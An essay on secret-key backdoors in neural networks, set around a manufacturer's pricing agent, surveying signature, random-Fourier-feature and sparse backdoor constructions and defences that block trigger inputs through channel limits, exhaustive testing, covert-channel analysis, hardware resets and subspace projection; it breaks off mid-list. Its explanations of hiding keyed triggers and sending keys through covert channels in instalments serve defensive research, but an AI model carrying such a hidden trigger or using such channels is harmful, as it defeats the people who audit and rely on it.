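# Blocking the inputs that could activate a secret-key backdoor in a committed neural network

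## Secret-key backdoors and the promise they undermine

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden mechanism that changes the network's output whenever the input carries a particular feature, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the network works as expected. For years, some researchers built detectors while others built backdoors that evaded them, and it was unclear which side would prevail. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) partly answered this question. It used modern cryptography to prove that whoever trains a network can plant a backdoor that no feasible amount of testing will find and that only the holder of a secret key can activate.

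Their result matters to anyone who relies on a network that someone else supplied. For example, a party (the committer) can try to bind itself by handing over or publishing the network that will make its decisions from then on. The party relying on this promise (the counterparty) can then examine the network instead of taking the committer's word.

Suppose a manufacturer sells through a retailer and also from its own web shop. The retailer fears that the shop will undercut it, so the manufacturer promises not to and hands over its pricing agent to support the promise. The agent is a neural network that takes in market data every hour (the retailer's price, rivals' prices, stock levels, recent orders) and outputs a price for the shop. The retailer can read every weight and run the network on any market data it can think of. If this network really does set the shop's prices, it determines how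 the shop will respond to any market, and having it should reassure the retailer much more than a written promise would.

Now suppose the manufacturer has put a backdoor in the weights. If the hour's market data contain a certain trigger, the price drops below the retailer's; otherwise, the network sets prices exactly as promised. Only the manufacturer has the secret key needed to make the trigger (hence a keyed trigger), so the retailer won't activate the backdoor by accident. The retailer has given something, perhaps shelf space, for a promise that the manufacturer can break whenever it chooses. Honest manufacturers lose too, because a retailer that can't tell a clean file from a backdoored one has no reason to offer more for the clean one.

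The closest example in Goldwasser and colleagues is a bank that outsources the training of a loan classifier to a firm called Snoogle. The bank tests the classifier on held-out data and finds it accurate. Snoogle then sells a "profile-cleaning" service that tells customers which few digits of their application to change, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves the loan. The bank's test was very unlikely to catch this because it measures accuracy on typical applications, and cleaned ones are extremely rare among those.

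### Two algorithms and a key

Formally, a backdoor is a pair of algorithms, Backdoor and Activate. Backdoor is a training procedure that takes training data and a security parameter n (roughly, how long the secrets are) and returns a network H and a key. Activate takes an input x and the key and returns an altered input x′ within a fixed small distance of x. If H is a yes/no classifier, it must give the opposite answer on x′. If H outputs a number between −1 and 1, the key holder also chooses a target, −1 or +1, and H(x′) must be close to that target. The pricing agent fits the numerical version if −1 stands for the lowest price the shop could charge and +1 for the highest.

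A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell H from a network that an honest training procedure would have produced. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows at most polynomially with n, and "can't tell" means that its edge over guessing shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in n. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if this holds for testers who can only feed in inputs and look at outputs, and white-box undetectable if it also holds for testers who have the network's complete description, including its weights. The retailer in the example has the weights, so a dishonest manufacturer would want a white-box undetectable backdoor.

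Either way the definition leaves the choice of honest procedure open, and a good deal hangs on that choice in the later constructions.

A backdoor is non-replicable if an observer who picks as many inputs as it has time for, and receives the activated version of each, is no better at producing a new activated input than someone who has never seen one. The definition compares two observers because ordinary networks already have adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to flip the network's answer. People can find these without a key, so no backdoor in such a network could meet a stricter requirement that nobody without the key ever finds an activated input.

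### From a checksum to a signature

Goldwasser and colleagues build their black-box construction from a simplified version. The builder splits the input's coordinates into n blocks and assigns each block a 1 if it contains an odd number of non-negative coordinates and a 0 otherwise, which gives an n-bit string. The builder also chooses a random secret n-bit string v and adds a small circuit to the network that compares the two strings. If they match, the circuit replaces the network's output with the sign of one coordinate reserved for this purpose. Otherwise, the original output goes through.

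If n = 3, v = 101 and the hour's market data give 100, the third block is wrong, and the manufacturer corrects it by flipping the sign of any one number in that block. If the data are deviations from an average, the block will often contain a number close to zero, whose flip is hard to notice. The manufacturer never needs more than n flips for the blocks, plus one for the coordinate that fixes the output, and usually needs fewer because about half the blocks will already be right by chance.

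An input chosen without knowing v matches it with probability 2^−n, because each of v's n bits agrees with probability one half. This probability comes from the random choice of v, not from how common or rare a market is, so selecting test cases carefully doesn't improve the odds. The paper suggests an n of around 2048, which puts the probability below one in 10^616. A retailer that ran 10^30 test markets would still have practically no chance of matching v.

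Testing already fails against the toy backdoor, but it has faults. Anyone who reads the network can find v in it, and someone who collects enough activated inputs can work out how to activate other inputs, after which anyone can use the clause.

A digital signature scheme solves the copying problem. It has a private key, which produces signatures on messages, and a public key, which lets anyone check a signature but not make one. The scheme is secure if an attacker that obtains signatures on many messages of its choice still can't produce a valid message-signature pair that it hasn't already received. Such schemes exist if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert) exist, which is about the weakest assumption used in cryptography.

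The altered network H reads its input as three parts (w, y, σ): a message w, a single bit y for the desired output, and a candidate signature σ. It then works like this:

- If σ is a valid signature on (w, y), the output is −1 when y = 1 and +1 when y = 0.
- Otherwise the output is whatever the original network h gives for the whole input.

The public key is in the weights, and the manufacturer keeps the private key. In the pricing agent, w would be nearly all of the market data, while y and σ would occupy digits that nobody looks at, such as the last digits of order volumes. When the manufacturer wants to break its commitment, it sets y to 1, signs, and puts the signature into those digits. The shop's price then falls to its floor. This changes at most n + 1 bits of the input, where n is now the length of the signature.

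No amount of testing will find this clause. H and h agree on every input that lacks a valid signature, so finding even one input on which they differ requires forging a signature, even for a tester who can read the weights. The weights may reveal that a signature check exists, and Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide it in their main construction. They sketch a variant with lattice-based signatures, whose check fits into a four-layer network and might pass for the product of training, but they have no proof that it would. A retailer that knows what a verification circuit looks like could therefore reject the file, but it could not trigger the clause.

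Past activations don't help because each signature covers only the w and y it came with. A signature for the ten o'clock market is useless at eleven, when the prices have moved. A retailer with a log of a hundred activations holds a hundred signed messages, but the security requirement already assumes that an attacker can have that many. The retailer can still replay a logged input exactly, and the disclosed network will put out the same low price again, which is decent evidence of a breach. But this evidence comes after the breach and doesn't show what the next activated input will look like.

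The retailer may not be able to remove the backdoor by training the network further on its own data. Goldwasser and colleagues show that in most natural versions of the signature construction, the signature check always fails on inputs without a signature, so training on such inputs doesn't change the check's weights. They also prove that one can rebuild any network as three copies of itself with a majority vote on top. Changing any single weight then doesn't alter the output, so every gradient is zero and gradient descent leaves the whole network unchanged. The rebuilt network has one extra layer and is roughly three times the size.

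### A backdoor in the random numbers

For white-box undetectability the same paper turns to a much narrower class of networks. Random Fourier features is a method for training a network with one hidden layer. Hidden unit i computes

cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)),

where x is the input, gᵢ is a vector of random Gaussian numbers, ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the inner product of the two, and bᵢ is a random phase. The method never trains the gᵢ. It only fits the weights that add up the hidden units, and the sign of the sum is the answer. In the pricing example, say that plus means "stay at or above the retailer's price" and minus means "go below".

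The dishonest trainer picks a secret vector, the key, then draws the gᵢ from a special distribution that makes the inner product of each gᵢ with the key extremely close to a half-integer such as 1/2, 3/2 or 5/2. Adding the key to the input activates the backdoor. It shifts the expression inside each cosine by 2π times this inner product, which is almost exactly an odd multiple of π, so the cosine changes sign. Because every hidden unit changes sign, their sum does too, and the network's answer flips. The proof assumes that the original sum was not vanishingly close to zero. The key can be sparse, so that adding it changes only a small fraction of the input's coordinates.

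To anyone without the key, the doctored gᵢ look like ordinary Gaussian noise. An efficient test that told them apart would also solve the lattice problems that underlie much of post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. Nothing else in the training has changed, so a proof that the manufacturer ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data would give the retailer little assurance unless it also covered where the random numbers came from. The retailer might insist on supplying them itself or generating them jointly with the manufacturer. That helps when the manufacturer contributes only computing power, but Goldwasser and colleagues regard the problem as considerably harder when it also contributes expertise, and they leave that case open.

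This clause has a weakness that the signature version lacks. The activated input is x plus the same key for every x. A retailer that sees one activated input, and knows from its own records what the market data should have been, can subtract that data from the input to recover the key. It can then flip any decision. It can also go back to the weights, take the inner product of each gᵢ with the key, and find all those half-integers, so a single use can expose the backdoor.

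The random-Fourier-feature backdoor was later found to have a further problem: an efficient adversary without the key can do better than the key holder. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, measure a backdoor's strength as the ratio of what the key holder can do to the best that such an adversary can do. They put this ratio below one for the random-Fourier-feature backdoor, and credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with the observation. The backdoor is still as hard to detect, but breaking the promise does not require the key.

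### Later constructions

Quanta Magazine (2023) noted that the 2022 work achieved its mathematical rigour by focusing on relatively simple models. The signature construction works for any network but has no proof of white-box undetectability. The white-box proofs cover only networks with one hidden layer and do not guarantee non-replicability. Later work has addressed these limits in several ways.

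*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) achieves white-box undetectability and non-replicability together, for networks in general, by changing the honest procedure used for comparison. In its setting, every supplier, honest or not, passes the trained network through an obfuscator before release. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but nobody can understand the code, and a supplier might want one to protect trade secrets or private training data. Among obfuscated networks, the one with the backdoor doesn't stand out. The paper also extends the idea to language models, with a trigger hidden in the wording of a text.

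This kind of backdoor is less of a threat to the promise than it sounds. It needs indistinguishability obfuscation, which is still far too slow for practical use. A retailer that asked for the network in order to inspect it also has some reason to refuse an obfuscated one, although ordinary weights are hard to interpret too.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, attack pre-trained image classifiers that people download, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. Their attack, Sparse Backdoor, uses one faint pattern that the attacker can add to any image. The pattern shifts the network's internal representation along a secret direction that involves only a few coordinates, and small changes to some of the weights in the final layers carry that shift through to the class the attacker wants. Random noise added to the same weights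 hides the changes. To detect them, a tester would have to solve Sparse PCA, the problem of deciding whether noisy data vary slightly more than expected along some unknown sparse direction. Researchers widely believe this is intractable when the signal is weak enough.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, the pattern made the networks assign between 93.5% and 99.6% of images to the target class, depending on the architecture. On a set of traffic signs with 43 classes, the averages were 61% to 75%, and results varied very widely between runs. Three existing detectors could barely distinguish the backdoored networks from clean ones, with an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Further training on a small amount of clean data weakened the backdoor in some networks, but in others the pattern still worked on more than 99% of images.

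The guarantee has two weaknesses. The tester's advantage tends to zero as the layers get wider, but with no stated rate, which Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge is less than signatures provide. The guarantee also compares the backdoored network only with a clean network that has had the same kind of noise added to its weights. They argue that noise alone doesn't plant a backdoor, so a sound detector has to let noisy clean networks pass. This is reasonable for a public repository that must not reject clean models. A retailer with one supplier can accept rejecting some clean models, so it could reject any file with signs of added noise if it can detect them, which the theorem doesn't rule out.

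The backdoor also lowered the accuracy of the ResNet-18 network, a common convolutional design. On CIFAR-10 it scored 86.8% both in its original form and with noise alone, but averaged 78.3% with the backdoor. Anyone with a test set and a good idea of the proper score could often detect that difference without inspecting the weights. The theorem is about what happens as networks grow, and this network is evidently too small for its result to hold. The vision transformer's accuracy fell only from 97.5% to 97.3%.

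In a July 2026 paper, Bogdanov and colleagues construct statistically undetectable backdoors, meaning that even a tester with unlimited computing power gains only a small advantage from seeing the full weights. The inputs must be whole numbers from a bounded range. The first layer must be a fixed random Gaussian matrix A that compresses n inputs into m numbers, with m much smaller than n, and the later layers must not magnify or shrink differences too much. The trainer picks a secret vector z with entries of +1 or −1, and samples A so that Az is almost zero. Then A(x + z) is almost the same as Ax, so the network gives nearly the same output for x + z as for x.

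The tester's advantage is on the order of √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors. If the first layer compresses 10,000 inputs into 100 numbers, √(m/n) is 0.1, which is large by cryptographic standards. A quick test comes close to this limit by adding up the squares of all the entries in A, since the total tends to be slightly low when the trainer has planted a z. However, Bogdanov and colleagues show that no efficient algorithm can find z, or anything nearly as good, if learning with errors, a central lattice problem in cryptography, is as hard as cryptographers suppose.

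This gives the key holder a pair of distant inputs with unusually close outputs, which isn't a trigger in the ordinary sense. The manufacturer could move every field of the market data by one unit, up or down according to z, and the shop's price would barely change, but it couldn't use z to force a low price. That might break a promise to react, such as a promise to follow the retailer's price upwards, because the manufacturer could mask the retailer's move with small shifts in all the other fields. It seems to be of little direct use for breaking a promise not to undercut.

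The constructions differ a good deal in what the key holder has to get into the input, and in whether one sighting is enough to copy it:

| Construction | Who fails to detect it | What has to reach the network | Copied after one sighting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature, Goldwasser and colleagues | Testers who only query | One output bit and a fresh signature | No |
| Random Fourier features, Goldwasser and colleagues | Efficient readers of the weights | A fixed vector added to the input | Yes |
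| Obfuscated networks, Kalavasis and colleagues | Efficient readers of the weights | A small change computed with the key for each input | No |
| Sparse Backdoor, Choudhary and colleagues | Efficient readers, in the limit of wide layers | A fixed faint pattern added to the image | Yes, by subtraction |
| Compressing first layer, Bogdanov and colleagues | All readers, up to a small advantage | A fixed vector of +1s and −1s added to the input | Yes, by subtraction |

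Every row has an entry in the third column. Undetectability hides the clause inside the file, but the key still has to get from the manufacturer to the running network through the input. The signature-backdoored pricing agent sets exactly the prices the clean network would have set until a valid signature appears in its market data. (With random Fourier features, the retailer has more to worry about, since inputs made without the key can also flip the answer.) The retailer can't find the clause but may be able to control the input.

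## Write access and the number of bits a key needs

The retailer's plan is to leave the clause where it is and keep the key away from it. Goldwasser and colleagues point the same way: because detection can fail completely, they call for research on neutralising backdoors without finding them. The case for doing this by controlling the input has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The escape clause (the hidden behaviour that breaks the promise) fires only on an input that carries the key.
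2. The committer therefore has to get such an input to the network through some channel.
3. The counterparty can control every channel the committer could use.
4. So the clause never fires, and the network behaves like a clean one.

The retailer doesn't need to know whether a clause exists, so the proofs of undetectability are no objection to this argument.

The first premise holds for the signature construction unless someone forges a signature, but it fails for random Fourier features, which can go wrong without the key. Keeping the key out also doesn't prevent ordinary adversarial examples.

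Whether the committer needs a channel depends on whether indirect influence counts as one. The manufacturer could cause an event, such as a burst of orders from one town, that would reach the network through accurate market data. If this counts as a channel, the second premise holds, but the retailer has far more channels to control.

Most of the trouble is with the third premise. The retailer may not know every channel, and it has to leave some of them open because a pricing agent can't respond to the market without market data. If the agent runs on the manufacturer's computers, the retailer may not control the input at all.

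### Counting the free bits

Write access is the committer's ability to influence any part of the network's input, directly or indirectly. In the pricing example, the manufacturer reports its own stock level, so it can write that number directly. It can also influence the order volumes indirectly by placing orders under other names. It has little influence over the retailer's price.

Remaining capacity is the number of bits of write access left after the counterparty has processed the input. If the manufacturer can still bring about N different inputs at one decision, the remaining capacity is log₂ N. Suppose the raw market data contain the stock level and 20 order volumes, each a 32-bit number. If the manufacturer can set all of them freely, it has 21 × 32 = 672 bits an hour. If the retailer takes the order volumes from a source the manufacturer can't influence and rounds the stock level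 to one of 16 steps, the manufacturer can still pick the step, which leaves it log₂ 16 = 4 bits.

With Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme, the key needs 512 bits for the signature plus one bit that sets the output. The unprocessed data have room for both. Goldwasser and colleagues list as a technical condition of their construction that the input must be longer than n + 1 bits when signatures are n bits long. The retailer can aim to break this condition, since a narrower input can't hold the whole key at once.

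A password is shorter than a signature. The manufacturer could pick 128 random bits as the password and store only their hash in the network. The hash is easy to compute from the password but infeasible to reverse, so someone who reads the weights might notice the hash check but couldn't work out the password. Unlike a signature, the password is the same every time, so the retailer can copy it from its logs after one use, though that hardly matters to a manufacturer that only wants to break its promise once.

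A committer that is a few bits short can overcome this more easily if the key is a signature than if it is a fixed password. With a fixed password, it has to wait for the missing bits to match by chance. If the retailer stops the manufacturer from controlling 40 of the 128 bits, and those 40 vary like coin flips, they will match about once in 2^40 hours, or 125 million years. But most signature schemes allow many valid signatures on the same message, so the manufacturer can keep signing until a signature matches the 40 bits it can't change. This takes about a trillion attempts, which is a large but not absurd amount of computing.

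Four bits an hour is far too few to send either key in a single hour, but if the network keeps earlier inputs in memory, the manufacturer can send the key in instalments. With hourly prices, the signature takes 512/4 = 128 hours, or five days and eight hours, and the password takes 128/4 = 32 hours. No starting signal is necessary, because the clause can check the most recent 128 hours every hour. The signature has to cover something the manufacturer knows in advance, such as next Friday's date, because the manufacturer can't predict the market that far ahead. Clearing the network's memory between decisions would stop the instalments, unless each hour's data also include the figures from previous hours.

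### Short triggers and long triggers

The manufacturer uses 128 bits because a much shorter key would be easy to discover and to trigger by accident. Suppose it used 4 free bits and made the clause fire on step 11 of the 16 stock levels. The retailer has the network too, so it could try all 16 levels and see the price collapse at one of them. Even if the retailer never looked, stock would reach step 11 in the ordinary course of business, and the agent would undercut the retailer when the manufacturer didn't intend it.

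So the manufacturer has a dilemma. The retailer can find a trigger with few possible values by trying them all, while a trigger with too many values to try needs a wide channel, which the retailer can narrow. The table assumes that the retailer can run the network a million times a second:

| Bits in the trigger | Possible values | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | Instant |
| 20 | About 1 million | 1 second |
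| 40 | About 1 trillion | 13 days |
| 60 | About 10^18 | 37,000 years |
| 128 | About 3 × 10^38 | About 10^25 years |

Keeping out a 512-bit signature is therefore not enough. A manufacturer that expects a filter can switch to a 60-bit password, which would pass through a 4-bit channel in 15 hours and still be infeasible to find at this speed. The retailer could search faster if it found the hash check in the weights, because it could then attack the hash without running the whole network each time. To be safe, the retailer has to reduce the remaining capacity to few enough bits that it can search every combination.

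The dilemma depends on the retailer being able to list every input the manufacturer could bring about and simulate the network on each. This is easy with 16 stock levels, but nobody has such a list for an agent that reads customers' emails. The clause may also depend on the manufacturer's bits together with the rest of the market, so that step 11 has an effect only when a certain rival's price ends in a 7. The retailer would then have to repeat the search for every market it cares about. It also has to recognise a breach when the simulation produces one, which is simple for a promise never to undercut but much harder for a promise to price "reasonably".

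### Older work on hidden channels

Computer security researchers have studied this kind of problem since the 1970s, but mostly to stop information from getting out. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. The retailer wants to stop information from getting in, but many of the channels that leak information out can also carry it in.

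Lampson sorted the leaks into three classes. Storage channels are places where one program can write and another can read, such as files. Legitimate channels exist to carry information but can carry more than they should. His example is the bill for the program's services, which can hide a few bits or tens of bits even if the customer restricts its format. Covert channels were never meant to carry information. For example, a program can send a message by varying its load on the machine, and another program can read the message from how slowly everything else runs.

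Some of these leaks are hard to foresee. In one of Lampson's cases, the operating system refuses to open a file for writing while another program is reading it. The confined program can only read the file, but the program's owner can try to open it for writing and learn from a refusal that the program has it open. By repeatedly opening and closing the file, the program can send its owner a stream of bits. The pricing agent could have the same problem if the manufacturer has read-only access to the market database. By holding a record open at the right moment, the manufacturer might delay an update, and the network would receive an old number.

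Lampson's remedies carry over as well. A confined program must have no memory from one call to the next, which also stops a key from arriving in instalments. The customer must determine everything that goes into the legitimate and covert channels, a rule Lampson calls masking. The customer therefore calculates the bill from the owner's published prices, and the owner may refuse the job. Similarly, the retailer would work out the agent's input itself from sources it trusts.

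Masking only covers the channels that someone has thought of. Lampson believed that an operating system has a finite, though surprisingly large, number of channels, but he doubted that there was any rigorous way to find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. He treated his own list as complete only for the sake of argument. The claim that the counterparty can control every channel also depends on having found them all.

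Gligor's (1993) manual for evaluating secure computers, *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, contains a closer precedent for a backdoor trigger. Gligor points out that covert channels can carry bad instructions in as well as secrets out. In his example, a trusted employee prints cheques with an unverified accounts program that contains a Trojan horse. The Trojan horse sends a permitted message to a less trusted user's process, which signals back through a covert channel. The signal lets that user influence which cheques the program prints. The Trojan horse corresponds to the escape clause here, and the signal corresponds to the key.

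### Reading every message is not enough

The retailer might try to keep its channels open and inspect whatever comes through them. A puzzle from 1983 shows the limits of inspection. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but the warden reads all their letters and delivers only the ones that look innocent, so they have to hide their plan inside such letters.

The puzzle grew out of nuclear test-ban verification. Simmons (1985) describes the arrangement in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*. Messages leave the host country encrypted so that the host can't forge them, and the host gets a key to decrypt them and check that they contain only what the parties agreed. If every message has two valid encryptions that decrypt to the same text, the sender can use one to signal 0 and the other to signal 1. The host decrypts the message, finds the expected text, and lets it through along with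 a hidden bit. Simmons calls this a subliminal channel.

In this version, if a message has r bits of redundancy to prove that it is genuine, the sender can use some of them for hidden communication, but each bit used this way weakens the proof by one bit. Digital signatures removed this tradeoff. In the two schemes that Simmons examines, a signed message is about three times as long as its text. One third is the text, one third provides the authentication, and the last third comes from a random number that the signer picks. By choosing this number deliberately, the signer can hide as many bits as the message openly carries. J. M. Pollard broke one of the two schemes within a week of the conference where Simmons presented the paper, but the other hides bits in the same way.

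Suppose a careful retailer requires the manufacturer to sign its stock reports, to prevent tampering, and passes each report to the pricing agent with the signature attached. Even if the stock figure is true, the signature gives the manufacturer hundreds of bits to choose. The retailer should check the signature, then remove it before passing the report on. More generally, the remaining capacity depends on how many different inputs the manufacturer could have sent. Confirming that each input is true doesn't reduce that number unless there is only one way to write the truth.

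The sequence and timing of messages can also carry bits. If the agent receives a timestamp with every order, the manufacturer can send a bit by choosing whether its own order arrives in an odd or an even second. Deleting the timestamps helps, but the list may still show which order came first.

### Why engineers settle for a limit

Lampson suggested limiting how much each covert channel could carry, a less demanding alternative to closing them all. The US Department of Defense later gave figures for such limits in its criteria for secure computers. The chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* classes more than 100 bits per second as high, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It accepts less than 1 bit per second in most settings, and it recommends that systems be able to log the use of any channel that may carry more than one bit in ten seconds.

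These limits are much too loose for keys, though they make sense for someone worried about the theft of large files. At 1 bit per second, a 128-bit password leaks in just over two minutes. Gligor calculates the speed of two real channels in the Secure Xenix operating system. One signals by whether a table is full and carries 47.63 bits per second. The other signals by whether a directory is empty and carries 0.512 bits per second, which is well within the acceptable range. At that rate, a 512-bit signature leaks in about 17 minutes.

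Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, identified the mistake in engineers' usual practice of describing a channel by its capacity, the rate at which it can carry information in the long run. A channel that carries 100 bits perfectly in its first second and only noise afterwards has a long-run capacity of zero, yet it can deliver an entire 100-bit password. Moskowitz and Kang propose asking how many bits can get through, in what time and how accurately. *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* similarly distinguishes systems that fail once a small, fixed amount of information gets through from systems that fail only if information keeps flowing fast enough. A network with a keyed trigger belongs to the first group.

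Moskowitz and Kang argue that many practical systems can't avoid the pitfalls of limiting channels by removing them altogether, because the channels are a by-product of things the systems need. For example, a database should confirm that it has saved a record, but the timing of the confirmation can carry a message.

In another of their examples, a database can be changed only if every holder of a copy approves. A spy among the holders can send a 1 by refusing and a 0 by approving. The system can add noise to this signal by making holders refuse at random, but this also blocks honest changes. With 15 holders, by their formulas, a 10% chance of random refusal cuts what the spy can send from 1 bit per attempt to about 0.15, and an honest change needs nearly five attempts on average. At 30%, the spy can send only about 0.005 bits per attempt, but an honest change needs more than 200 attempts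 on average.

Narrowing other channels slows a system much less. Gligor describes one that uses the serial numbers an operating system gives to new processes. A program can start two processes and check whether their numbers are consecutive to find out whether another program started one in between. Assigning the numbers at random nearly eliminates this channel and barely slows the system. Fuzzy time, a technique that makes the clocks programs can read less precise, slowed one system by 5 to 6%.

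The retailer therefore has to limit the total number of bits the manufacturer can get into the network's memory at any one time. If b bits are free in each round and the network's memory covers m rounds, a key can have up to b × m bits, however slowly they arrive. A retailer that can run 2^40 simulations has to keep this product at 40 or below. With 4 free bits an hour, the memory can cover at most ten hours.

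## Restricting what the network can observe

The 40-bit limit covers only the part of the input that the manufacturer can influence, so the retailer would have to repeat its search for every state of the rest of the market. It can avoid this by shrinking the whole observation, including the parts it trusts. If the observation space, the set of all inputs the network can receive at one decision, is small enough, the retailer can run the network on every input before accepting the promise.

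### Testing every input

Suppose the retailer lets the pricing agent observe six things. The retailer's price, the lowest rival price, the stock level and the number of recent orders each take one of 16 levels. The wholesale cost takes one of eight levels, and one bit records whether it is a weekend. That makes 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 3 + 1 = 20 bits, or 1,048,576 possible inputs. At 1,000 inputs a second, the retailer can check the network's price for every input in about 17 minutes.

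The retailer can now detect a trigger that combines stock level 11 with one particular rival price, because the resulting bad price is among the million that the retailer checks. The same check catches adversarial examples and ordinary training errors, since the retailer doesn't need to know what causes a bad price. The proofs of undetectability don't rule this out, because they apply to testers who can try only a tiny fraction of the inputs. A 20-bit input is also too short to contain a cryptographic key.

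A retailer that can do all this hardly needs the network. It could store the million prices in a table, which takes about a megabyte at one byte each, and insist that the shop use the table. The manufacturer could also have supplied the table to begin with. So exhaustive testing works best for promises about simple situations, where a neural network adds the least. Rounding also makes the agent less responsive, since an agent that observes only 16 price levels can't react to a change of a few cents.

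### Memory and chance

The count of 1,048,576 is correct only if the network remembers nothing between decisions. If it remembers earlier inputs, the retailer has to test every possible history of inputs, and m rounds of b bits each have 2^(b × m) possible histories. Two rounds of 20 bits have 2^40, which would take 35 years to test at 1,000 a second. Three rounds would take 37 million years. If the network remembered five rounds, the retailer would have to cut each observation to 4 bits to bring the testing time back to 17 minutes.

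A network can recognise a password even if its memory is too small to hold one. It can store the password in its weights and use its memory only to count how many instalments have arrived correctly in a row. For a 128-bit password in 4-bit instalments, the count runs from 0 to 31, which fits into 5 bits. If the retailer can set the memory directly, it can detect this by trying every input with each of the 32 memory values. With 15 bits of input, that is again 1,048,576 cases, and they cover input histories of any length. But ordinary recurrent networks often carry hundreds of numbers forward from one decision to the next. Even a hundred 32-bit numbers take up 3,200 bits, which is too many to test exhaustively, so the retailer would have to round the numbers heavily or erase them.

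Networks that choose their actions at random take longer to test. Suppose that on one input the network undercuts the retailer 1% of the time. The retailer would probably not see this in a single run, and needs 459 runs for a 99% chance of seeing it. Running every input 459 times takes about five and a half days. If the network instead outputs a probability for each price and ordinary software then draws one, the retailer can read the probabilities directly and save most of this time. The retailer also has to make sure that the manufacturer doesn't supply the random numbers for the draw, since the manufacturer could then choose the outcome.

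Erasing the memory between decisions keeps the test short but makes some conditional promises impossible. Tit-for-tat, for example, requires cooperating in the first round and then copying the other side's last move. A network that has no memory and receives only the current hour's data can't follow this strategy. If the retailer undercut the shop an hour ago and has since put its price back up, the network can't distinguish it from a retailer that never undercut the shop.

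The retailer can restore tit-for-tat by keeping the record itself and passing in one extra bit for whether it undercut the shop in the previous hour. This doubles the testing time to 35 minutes. Other promises need more bits. If the price should depend on the exact sequence of the retailer's last six prices, those prices alone take 6 × 4 = 24 bits. A promise to treat the retailer as a good long-term partner would need a record that nobody can reduce to a few bits in advance. The record can also become a channel, because if it includes the shop's own past prices, the manufacturer can write to it by setting those prices.

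### A precedent from chip design

Chip makers face a similar problem when they build a processor from parts they don't fully trust. One engineer or outside supplier can add a few malicious lines to a design, and testers are unlikely to find them. In *Silencing Hardware Backdoors* (2011), Waksman and Sethumadhavan proposed leaving the backdoor in place and blocking its trigger, as the retailer plans to do.

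Waksman and Sethumadhavan sort digital triggers into three types. A ticking timebomb goes off a set number of clock cycles after the part powers on. A single-shot cheat code is one special input value, such as a particular memory address. A sequence cheat code arrives in pieces over many cycles. They compare cheat codes to a key that identifies the attacker to the hidden circuit. Of 19 digital attacks in a contest for building hardware backdoors, 11 used single-shot codes, 5 used sequences and 3 used timebombs.

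The retailer can't stop a timebomb by closing the manufacturer's channels, because the manufacturer chooses the moment in advance and doesn't need to send a message. The pricing agent's clause might fire on its 5,000th decision, or on a certain date if the market data include the date.

Waksman and Sethumadhavan defend against timebombs by switching each untrusted part off and on again before it has run for longer than the testers ran it. If the testers watched it for about a million cycles, it never runs longer than that in use, so a circuit that misbehaves only later never does so. The chip saves its place in the program to main memory, which stays on, and resumes from there. A timebomb can't keep its count in main memory, because writing it there would be misbehaviour within the tested period, which the testers are assumed to catch. Permanent memory hidden inside the part could preserve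 the count through a reset. Flash memory tolerates only a limited number of writes, so Waksman and Sethumadhavan suggest wearing it out by switching the part off and on repeatedly.

Scrambling the data defends against single-shot codes, which are triggers contained in a single value. Many parts of a chip only move data around, so a small trusted circuit can combine each value with a random number on the way in and reverse this on the way out. The part then never receives the value the attacker sent. An attacker could respond with a trigger so broad that 1% of scrambled values set it off, but then the probability that 10,000 random tests all miss it is below 10^−43.

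Some parts have to compute with the data, so the data must be scrambled in a way that lets the trusted circuit recover the correct result. If a part squares numbers, the trusted circuit can multiply the input x by a random nonzero y, receive x²y² back, and divide by y² to get x². Where no such scrambling works, Waksman and Sethumadhavan propose having several designers build the same part and comparing the results.

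To block triggers that depend on a sequence of inputs, the hardware defense shuffles the inputs or inserts dummy ones, so that no long run arrives in the order the attacker chose. Control inputs, which tell a hardware component what to do, can't be scrambled without changing the operation, but they have few enough combinations to test them all. In the cores of the OpenSPARC T2 processor, the largest set of control inputs had 262,144 combinations. In simulations of another processor, all the measures together slowed programs by just under 1% on average.

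Resets and exhaustive tests work directly for the pricing agent, but scrambling mostly doesn't. The agent has to interpret the prices it receives, whereas a memory controller can store a number without interpreting it. Shuffling works for inputs whose sequence has no meaning. For example, if the agent receives 20 recent orders and their sequence doesn't matter for the price, shuffling them randomly removes up to 61 bits that the manufacturer could use to send a trigger.

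### Projecting observations onto their usual directions

Many agents need more than 20 bits of input. An agent that plays a video game may receive four screens of 84 × 84 pixels at once, or 28,224 numbers. In *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022) remove only the parts of such an observation that hardly ever vary in ordinary use.

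Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect rewards, and the result is a policy, a rule that maps observations to actions. Bharti and colleagues consider a user who downloads a policy from someone untrustworthy and can't afford to retrain it. Their method puts a filter in front of the policy:

1. Run the suspect policy somewhere known to be free of triggers, and record n observations, each a list of D numbers measured from their averages.
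2. Calculate how these numbers vary together (their covariance). This gives D perpendicular directions, ranked by how much the recorded observations vary along each.
3. Keep the top d directions, which form the "safe subspace", and discard the rest.
4. In use, project every new observation onto the safe subspace. This means keeping its components along the d directions and setting the others to zero.
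5. Run the policy on the projected observation and take the action it picks.

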